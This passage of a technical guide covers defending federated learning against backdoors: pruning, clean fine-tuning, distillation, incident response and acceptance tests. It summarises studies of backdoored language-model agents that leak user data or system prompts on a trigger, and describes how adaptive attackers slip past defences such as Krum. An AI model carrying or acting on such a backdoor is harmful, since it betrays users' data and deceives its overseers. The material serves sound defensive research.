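$$w \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{if } |w-\mu| > \Delta\,\sigma$$

For example, with $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 3$, this removes every weight above 0.15 or below −0.15. On MNIST, the three steps together cut the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 4.7%, while accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the attack success rate fell to 6.4% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

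These results come from client-side attacks on small networks, and the last step may not carry over. Wu and colleagues argue that a backdoor needs extreme weights when more neurons support the correct label than support the attacker's. In a network with many spare neurons, the backdoor can win by numbers instead. They suggest this as the reason why removing extreme weights without pruning worked on a network with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, but not on one with 20 and 50. ResNet-18 is much larger than either, so a backdoor in it might not need extreme weights even after some pruning. Li and colleagues describe only the pruning step, so how the full procedure would do against an inherited backdoor remains open. (Chen Wu co-wrote both papers, which makes a careless test of the pruning step less likely.)

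A repair can lower the attack success rate and still leave the model mislabeling triggered images. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) also requires the model to give these images their correct labels. If a pruned classifier labels a triggered fracture "pneumonia" instead of the attacker's target, "healthy", the attack has failed but the diagnosis is still wrong. Neither pruning study reports how often its repaired model labels triggered images correctly.

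### Does training on clean data remove the backdoor?

Clean fine-tuning is attractive because a federation does it anyway. In Li and colleagues' ablation, it reduced an image backdoor to about 10% when only the initialisation was poisoned. Evidence from language models is less encouraging.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents, language models that use software tools or browse the web for a user. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared in a customer record or web page, the agent sent the user's information to the attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned compromised models on clean data. On τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, they fine-tuned on a clean version of the dataset they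 had poisoned, and the attack still worked every time.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Another backdoored agent received a reward for completing τ-Bench tasks. After three passes over 200 tasks, its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. None of the training tasks contained the trigger, so the agent was never penalised for responding to it.

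Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, a detector that subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. It finds the main directions of change and flags any task that activates them unusually strongly. The detector caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so its alarms were useless. They attribute the false alarms to the clean data used to set the detector's normal range, which differed from the test tasks. On WebArena, however, that data came from the same browsing environment, so finding a close enough match may be hard. A more basic problem for a federation is that if the weights before fine-tuning already contain the backdoor, subtraction cancels it, just as it does when a server compares client updates.

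A second study, *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), found that a backdoor partly survived fine-tuning. The backdoor was triggered by a long enough input, which made the model reveal its confidential system prompt. The researchers planted it with programming examples and then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles from AG-News. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. Clean accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an accuracy check would not have revealed it.

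In the third study, the backdoor almost disappeared. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, tested a federated medical question-answering model with 8 billion parameters that advertised a particular clinic when a patient asked for a recommendation. After the final round, clients trained their own copies on clean questions and answers, five pairs per step:

| Local training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
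|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 95 | 87 | 85 | 80 | 42 | 15 | 8 |

The result covers one dataset and one model. It also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on when researchers stop. If they had stopped after 20 steps, they could have reported that the backdoor survived, but by 100 steps it was nearly gone.

#### Why the results differ

Training length explains the decline within the medical experiment, but not the difference between studies. The medical clients trained on at most 500 question-answer pairs, counting repeats. In the largest τ-Bench run, the model trained on 5,000 examples twice, for a total 20 times as large, and the backdoor remained.

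The backdoor may have survived clean training on τ-Bench because the learning rate was only a tenth of the one used to plant it. But it also survived on WebArena, where Boisvert and colleagues used learning rates ten to twenty times higher than in the clean τ-Bench runs. They updated every weight in both cases, so frozen weights can't explain either result. Freezing could still make a backdoor harder to remove in a federation that trains only adapters.

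Using clean data that resembles the original task also does not seem to be enough to remove a backdoor. The medical and WebArena experiments both used closely related data and got opposite results. The news articles in the MetaBackdoor experiment were unrelated to programming, yet they weakened the attack considerably.

Zhu and colleagues attribute their result to the type of trigger. They argue that training on ordinary text gradually weakens a trigger based on meaning, whereas a rare word would be harder to remove. This is a conjecture, because they did not run the same test with a rare word. The WebArena trigger was also ordinary language, but it was a fixed passage about website accessibility, not a request that a user might naturally make.

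Another possibility is that a backdoor fades faster when its trigger occurs naturally in the clean data. Patients sometimes ask for a clinic, and some news articles are long enough to activate a length trigger. In both cases, clean examples would train the model to respond correctly to the trigger. The fixed passages in the agent experiments would almost never occur by chance. This explanation fits all three results, but nobody has tested it, and the attacks differ in other ways. For example, Boisvert and colleagues used very high poisoning rates (50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena), which may have made their backdoors unusually durable.

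Researchers could separate these explanations by planting a rare-word trigger in one copy of a model and an equally strong meaning-based trigger in another, then giving both copies the same clean training. For now, an operator can't predict whether an unknown backdoor will fade. A client that repairs its own copy has to avoid replacing it with the server's next model, which may still be compromised.

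### Distilling from a cleaner teacher

Distillation can transfer useful behaviour to a new model without copying the old weights. *Federated Unlearning* uses it to remove a malicious client's influence. The server subtracts that client's updates, which damages the model, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the previous global model on unlabelled data. If the backdoor came from the foundation model, however, the previous global model is compromised too, and so is an average of the current clients' models.

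Better teachers would be a checkpoint from before the compromise, or models that a few hospitals trained from random weights on their own scans. The new model should also start from trusted weights, since distillation may not remove a backdoor that the starting weights already contain.

The examples matter as much as the teacher. Even a compromised teacher gives ordinary answers on scans without triggers, so a new model would have little opportunity to learn the backdoor from them. The same teacher would repeatedly produce the backdoored answers on the poisoned synthetic dataset. Even with a clean teacher, the server should leave any suspect labels out of the loss. This approach appears to be untested against a backdoor that a whole federation inherited, so it is better suited to saving training time than to certifying a model as clean.

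### What to do if the compromise comes to light during training

The order of the steps matters, because a server that distils on poisoned data renews the backdoor in every round.

1. **Stop all use of the synthetic dataset.** This includes distillation, validation and any other product that uses the data. A server that blends in the foundation model's weights should stop that too. The operator should keep a read-only copy of the dataset for the investigation. If the alarm turns out to be false, the federation has lost only a little time.
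2. **Pause training and releases.** If a wrong answer could cause serious harm, the operator should withdraw any deployed version and return to one that predates the compromise. Where that isn't possible, activation caps can reduce the risk in the meantime.
3. **Find out how and when the backdoor entered.** Request logs may reveal a malicious prompt, and hashes may reveal a swapped file. The answer determines which checkpoints are safe and which other products are affected. If the poison came from the clients' own data, they have to filter it before any further training.
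4. **Retrain if a trusted start is available.** For a small classifier, this should be the default. Even for a large language model, the federation has to repeat only its own fine-tuning, provided that it can get a clean base model.
5. **Repair the model only if retraining has to wait.** The clients can fine-tune it without the synthetic dataset, then report neuron activity so that the server can prune it. They should measure the backdoor at several points, since a single early result could be misleading. More fine-tuning can then recover some of the lost accuracy.
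6. **Keep the repaired model separate.** Until a clean model replaces it, nobody should use it as a teacher, a data generator or the starting point for another product.

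## Testing whether the defences work

Published results are a poor guide to how well a defence will work in a particular federation. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10. When they reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection, only one both stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on federated defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST and 40% used simple attacks. An operator therefore has to test the defences on its own system.

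### The acceptance test

The operator plants a known backdoor in an isolated copy of the system and checks whether the defences work against it. The copy should have the same code, model, number of clients and training schedule as the real system. The hospitals can run the test clients on their own scans, or the operator can divide public scans among simulated hospitals, in shares about as uneven as those of the real hospitals.

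1. One team chooses a trigger that never occurs in real scans, and a target label. It doesn't tell the team that runs the defences, which might otherwise tune them to that trigger.
2. The first team plants the backdoor through the shared model. For the synthetic-data routes, a script can add triggered, mislabelled examples to a copy of the dataset. For downloaded weights, the team trains the backdoor into a copy of the model. The clients' data stays clean.
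3. The operator trains the system four times, with and without the backdoor and with and without the defences.
4. Afterwards, the operator deletes the test models and poisoned datasets, so that none of them can reach the real system.

| Run | Backdoor | Defences | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Off | Gives normal accuracy and the attack-free baseline |
| B | Yes | Off | Confirms that the test backdoor works |
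| C | No | On | Shows what the defences cost, and gives a baseline for run D |
| D | Yes | On | Shows how much of the backdoor remains |

If the backdoor fails in run B, its failure in run D is not evidence that the defences work. Run C matters because a defence that damages the model can change how often the model outputs the target label, even without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting this no-attack case, which most of the papers they reviewed did not discuss.

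To test the checks on prompts and requests, the operator can add a harmless sentence to a request after the template leaves storage and see whether the log comparison detects it. A script that edits the dataset does not test these checks.

The trigger has to go into the raw input, before any preprocessing. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that most attack implementations add it afterwards, which no real attacker could do. One implementation also allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and its attack became much weaker when the researchers fixed the error.

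In each run, the operator measures clean accuracy and attack success for every client as well as on average. *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes testing one global model on a common dataset from testing each client's final model on that client's own data. A federation with non-IID data needs both. Suppose the attack succeeds on 1% of triggered scans at nine hospitals and 60% at the tenth. The average is 6.9%, which might look acceptable even though the tenth hospital has a serious problem. In a cross-device system with millions of phones, the operator can test a sample of them and report results for the worst-affected 5% alongside the average.

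### Subtracting the attack-free baseline

Triggered inputs that already belong to the target class should not count towards the attack success rate. If the target class is "healthy" and 100 of 1,000 triggered scans really are healthy, even a perfect classifier would have a 10% attack success rate. *BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors, avoids this by measuring attack success only on inputs from other classes.

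Even models without a backdoor can give the target label to many triggered inputs. In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, this baseline rate ranged from 11.03% to 42.11% on SST-2, depending on the setting, but only from 0.73% to 2.26% on AG-News.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose correcting for this with the attack success rate difference:

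$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \left|\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

The backdoored model and the baseline model receive the same triggered inputs. In the cross-silo SST-2 system with IID data, the attack through the foundation model had a success rate of 99.77% and the baseline was 42.11%, so the backdoor added 57.66 percentage points. The client-side attack in the cross-device system looked moderately strong at 65.76%, but the baseline was 22.29%, so the backdoor added 43.47 points, about two-thirds of the measured rate.

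When the baseline is high, the difference can also make a nearly complete takeover look partial. The 57.66-point difference is nearly the maximum possible, because only 57.89% of the triggered reviews were left for the backdoor to change. The operator should therefore report both rates next to the difference. The operator should also drop the absolute value, which hides whether the attack raised or lowered the rate. In the FedMD experiment where the client-side attack accidentally taught the model to avoid the target label, the rate was 0.13% with the attack and 32.61% without it. The formula gives 32.48 points, as if the attack had worked.

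An operator can't estimate the baseline from clean accuracy. In the cross-silo example, the unattacked model classified 90.71% of ordinary reviews correctly. If half the reviews were positive, it mislabelled at most about 19% of the positive ones, well below the 42.11% baseline. The trigger, an odd token at the end of the review, seems to have made even this model more likely to answer "negative".

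Triggers that rewrite the text can raise the baseline much further. Shen and colleagues measured how often clean models gave the target label on SST-2:

| Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word (BERT) | 8.92% | 100% |
| Sentence structure (BERT) | 25.46% | 98.18% |
| Sentence structure (LSTM, an older kind of network) | 47.59% | 93.08% |
| Biblical style (BERT) | 79.98% | 94.70% |

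Rewriting a review can lead even a model without a backdoor to give the target label, because the rewrite can change the review's meaning so that the label becomes correct, or produce text unlike anything in the training data. The biblical-style backdoor added only 14.72 points, so a defence that seemed to leave 80% of it intact might have removed it completely.

The clean comparison model needs training data similar to the backdoored model's. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* pre-trained its clean model on the same synthetic dataset without the triggered examples. But leaving them out also changes the class balance, because they all have the target label. A closer match would keep those examples but remove their triggers and correct their labels.

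### How many triggered inputs are enough

Suppose a defended model resists the trigger on all 300 test scans. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the scans are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true rate is therefore probably below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of inputs approximates the bound, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 inputs. A hospital with only 20 suitable scans gets a bound of 14%, which is too weak to clear that hospital on its own.

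The bound applies only to the trigger in the test. Testing 300 scans with a white square doesn't show whether a tennis ball or a faint pattern would activate a backdoor. The scans also have to be independent. Thirty similar scans from each of ten patients make 300 images but may provide little more information than ten independent scans.

Comparing a defended model with a baseline takes more data. If both rates are about 12% and each model is tested on a separate set of 300 inputs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about five points. Narrowing it to two points takes about 2,000 inputs per model. Running the same inputs through both models usually narrows the margin, because the two results then share much of their random variation.

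None of this covers variation between training runs. The same system can produce a different model when the random starting values or the selection of clients change, so the operator should repeat each run with several random seeds. Even five successful repetitions are weak evidence, because by the same formula up to 45% of training runs could fail the test.

### What to vary

A defence that passes with one backdoor may fail with another, so the operator should vary at least these factors:

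| Factor | Settings to try |
|---|---|
| Entry route | Starting weights, pre-training data, distillation data, and weights mixed in at aggregation, as far as the system uses them |
| Trigger type | A patch, a natural object and a faint pattern for images. An odd token, a fixed sentence and a writing style for text. At least one clean-label attack |
| Poisoning ratio | For example 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the whole dataset |
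| Data imbalance | IID data, the federation's real distribution, and a more uneven one |
| Number of rounds | Measurements from the first round to the last, and after any later fine-tuning |
| Attacker's knowledge | None, and full knowledge of the defences |

The strength of the planted backdoor also matters. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) planted backdoors with conservative, moderate and aggressive training. All the models had clean accuracy between 91% and 95%, so an operator could not tell from accuracy which backdoor had been trained most aggressively.

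Testing every combination is rarely practical. Four routes, four triggers, four ratios, three data distributions and two kinds of attacker make 384 combinations, before repeating any runs. A smaller test plan starts with the most likely attack, changes one factor at a time, and then combines the settings that did the most damage. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues for realistic client participation, mixed kinds of data imbalance, and measures that account for the model's usefulness.

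Testing a defence against difficult attacks doesn't replace testing it against simple ones. When Abad and colleagues tested a clustering-based data filter against BadNets, a simple patch attack, the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time.

### Standardised comparison with BackFed

BackFed is open-source software for running federated backdoor experiments under common conditions. It includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, and covers images, sentiment analysis and next-word prediction. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients. Dao and colleagues tested an attack in which malicious clients took part whenever the server happened to select them, and another in which they all took part in a single round and scaled up their updates. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a fixed patch, in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

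| Aggregation rule | Repeated attack | Single scaled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |

Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. It was the best of these rules or close to it against one attack and the worst against the other, so a paper that tested only one attack could have ranked it near the top or at the bottom. Krum failed against the scaled attack because the malicious updates were close to one another.

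None of the aggregation rules reliably stopped triggers that the attacker had optimised against the model. One such attack had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 under every rule except one, which lowered the rate to 60.8%. An optimised trigger already worked on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. It was exploiting ordinary weaknesses of the classifier, which would remain even if a defence removed the backdoor completely.

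BackFed also reports the backdoor's highest success rate in any round and its lifespan, the number of rounds for which the success rate stays above 50% after the attack stops. These measures can reveal a strong or lasting backdoor that a low average would miss. Under a rule called Robust Learning Rate, the fixed patch's success rate averaged only 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but it had peaked at 100%, and the backdoor had a lifespan of 97 rounds. For a shared-model attack, the operator should count the lifespan from the last round in which poisoned data or weights entered training.

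BackFed does not cover a compromised shared model. It assumes a trustworthy server, and its attacks start from a model trained without attackers. An operator could probably adapt it by loading a backdoored starting model and making every client honest. Testing the distillation route would also require adding the server's distillation step.

### An attacker who knows the defences

About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested against an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack to get past the defence. Their introduction says such tests almost never happen, which doesn't fit this count. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an extreme version, the *full-information adaptive attacker*, who knows the aggregation rule and its settings and sees every honest update before sending the malicious ones. Few real attackers could do this, but a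 defence that withstands the best possible attack of this kind should also withstand weaker ones.

Fenaux and colleagues' theory concerns the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier checks catch updates far from the honest ones. Fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors introduced through small changes. Either defence alone leaves a range of distances in which the attacker can succeed, so the researchers combine the two.

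For example, to get past Krum, the attacker starts with a fully malicious update and moves it towards the average honest update until Krum selects it. One malicious client out of 20 was enough. Fenaux and colleagues then added fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set, and raised the number of malicious clients to eight. The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Outlier defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Attack success alone | Attack success with fine-tuning, eight malicious clients | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
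|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.34 | 26.87 | 76.03 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.61 | 13.66 | 74.86 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.86 | 35.51 | 79.56 |

FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, and Multi-Metrics scores them with three measures of distance. Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations "undefeated", but they count an attack as successful only if it works more than 50% of the time. A hospital would consider a defence a failure if a trigger still worked on a third of scans. Ordinary error probably explains little of such a rate, because the same combinations kept the success rate of non-adaptive attacks between 3% and 4% in eleven of twelve tests. Attacks with two to four malicious clients defeated three other combinations.

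The claim of worst-case security also assumes that distance alone determines whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues relied on this assumption when they tested the combined defences with the attacks they had designed for the outlier checks, arguing that the best attack on those checks is also the best attack on the combination. But an attacker who simulated the fine-tuning might find an update at the same distance that survives it better.

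Hammer and Anvil does not cover a compromised shared model either. With no malicious clients, there is no distance to measure. The theory's prediction that small deviations are easy to remove does not apply, because an inherited backdoor can be deeply trained before the first client update. The fine-tuning step could still help if the server had clean data from a source other than the suspect generator.

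For a shared-model attack, the equivalent attacker knows every defence in advance and cannot see the clients' private updates, but can simulate the whole federation on public data and adjust the poison until it survives. The acceptance test should do the same for each defence in use, including correctly labelled poison against label checks, examples optimised to look ordinary against gradient filters, and triggers trained to stay below the caps. If the operator relies on clean fine-tuning, the test should use a model whose backdoor has already survived simulated client training.

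### Common wrong conclusions

| Conclusion | Observation that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|
| The server rejected no clients, so there was no attack. | In run B, the test backdoor works although every client is honest and every update looks normal. |
| The server rejected some clients, so there was an attack. | The same rule rejects clients in run C, which has no attack. One BackFed detector had a false-positive rate of 99.1% in rounds without malicious clients. |
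| Clean accuracy is normal, so the model has no backdoor. | Runs A and B have similar clean accuracy but very different attack success rates. |
| The target label appears on 40% of triggered inputs, so the model has a backdoor. | A clean model with the same training gives that label about as often. |
| Attack success fell, so the defence removed the backdoor. | Clean accuracy fell sharply too, or triggered inputs now get a different wrong label. |
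| Average attack success is low, so every client is safe. | The results for individual clients include one with a high rate. |
| The trigger failed 300 times, so the model is clean. | A different trigger works on the same model. |
| The backdoor was gone after the last round, so it will stay gone. | Attack success rises again after a little more training on the suspect data, or when someone exports the model without its caps. |
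| The scanner raised no alarm, so the download is safe. | The same scanner also misses the test backdoor. |
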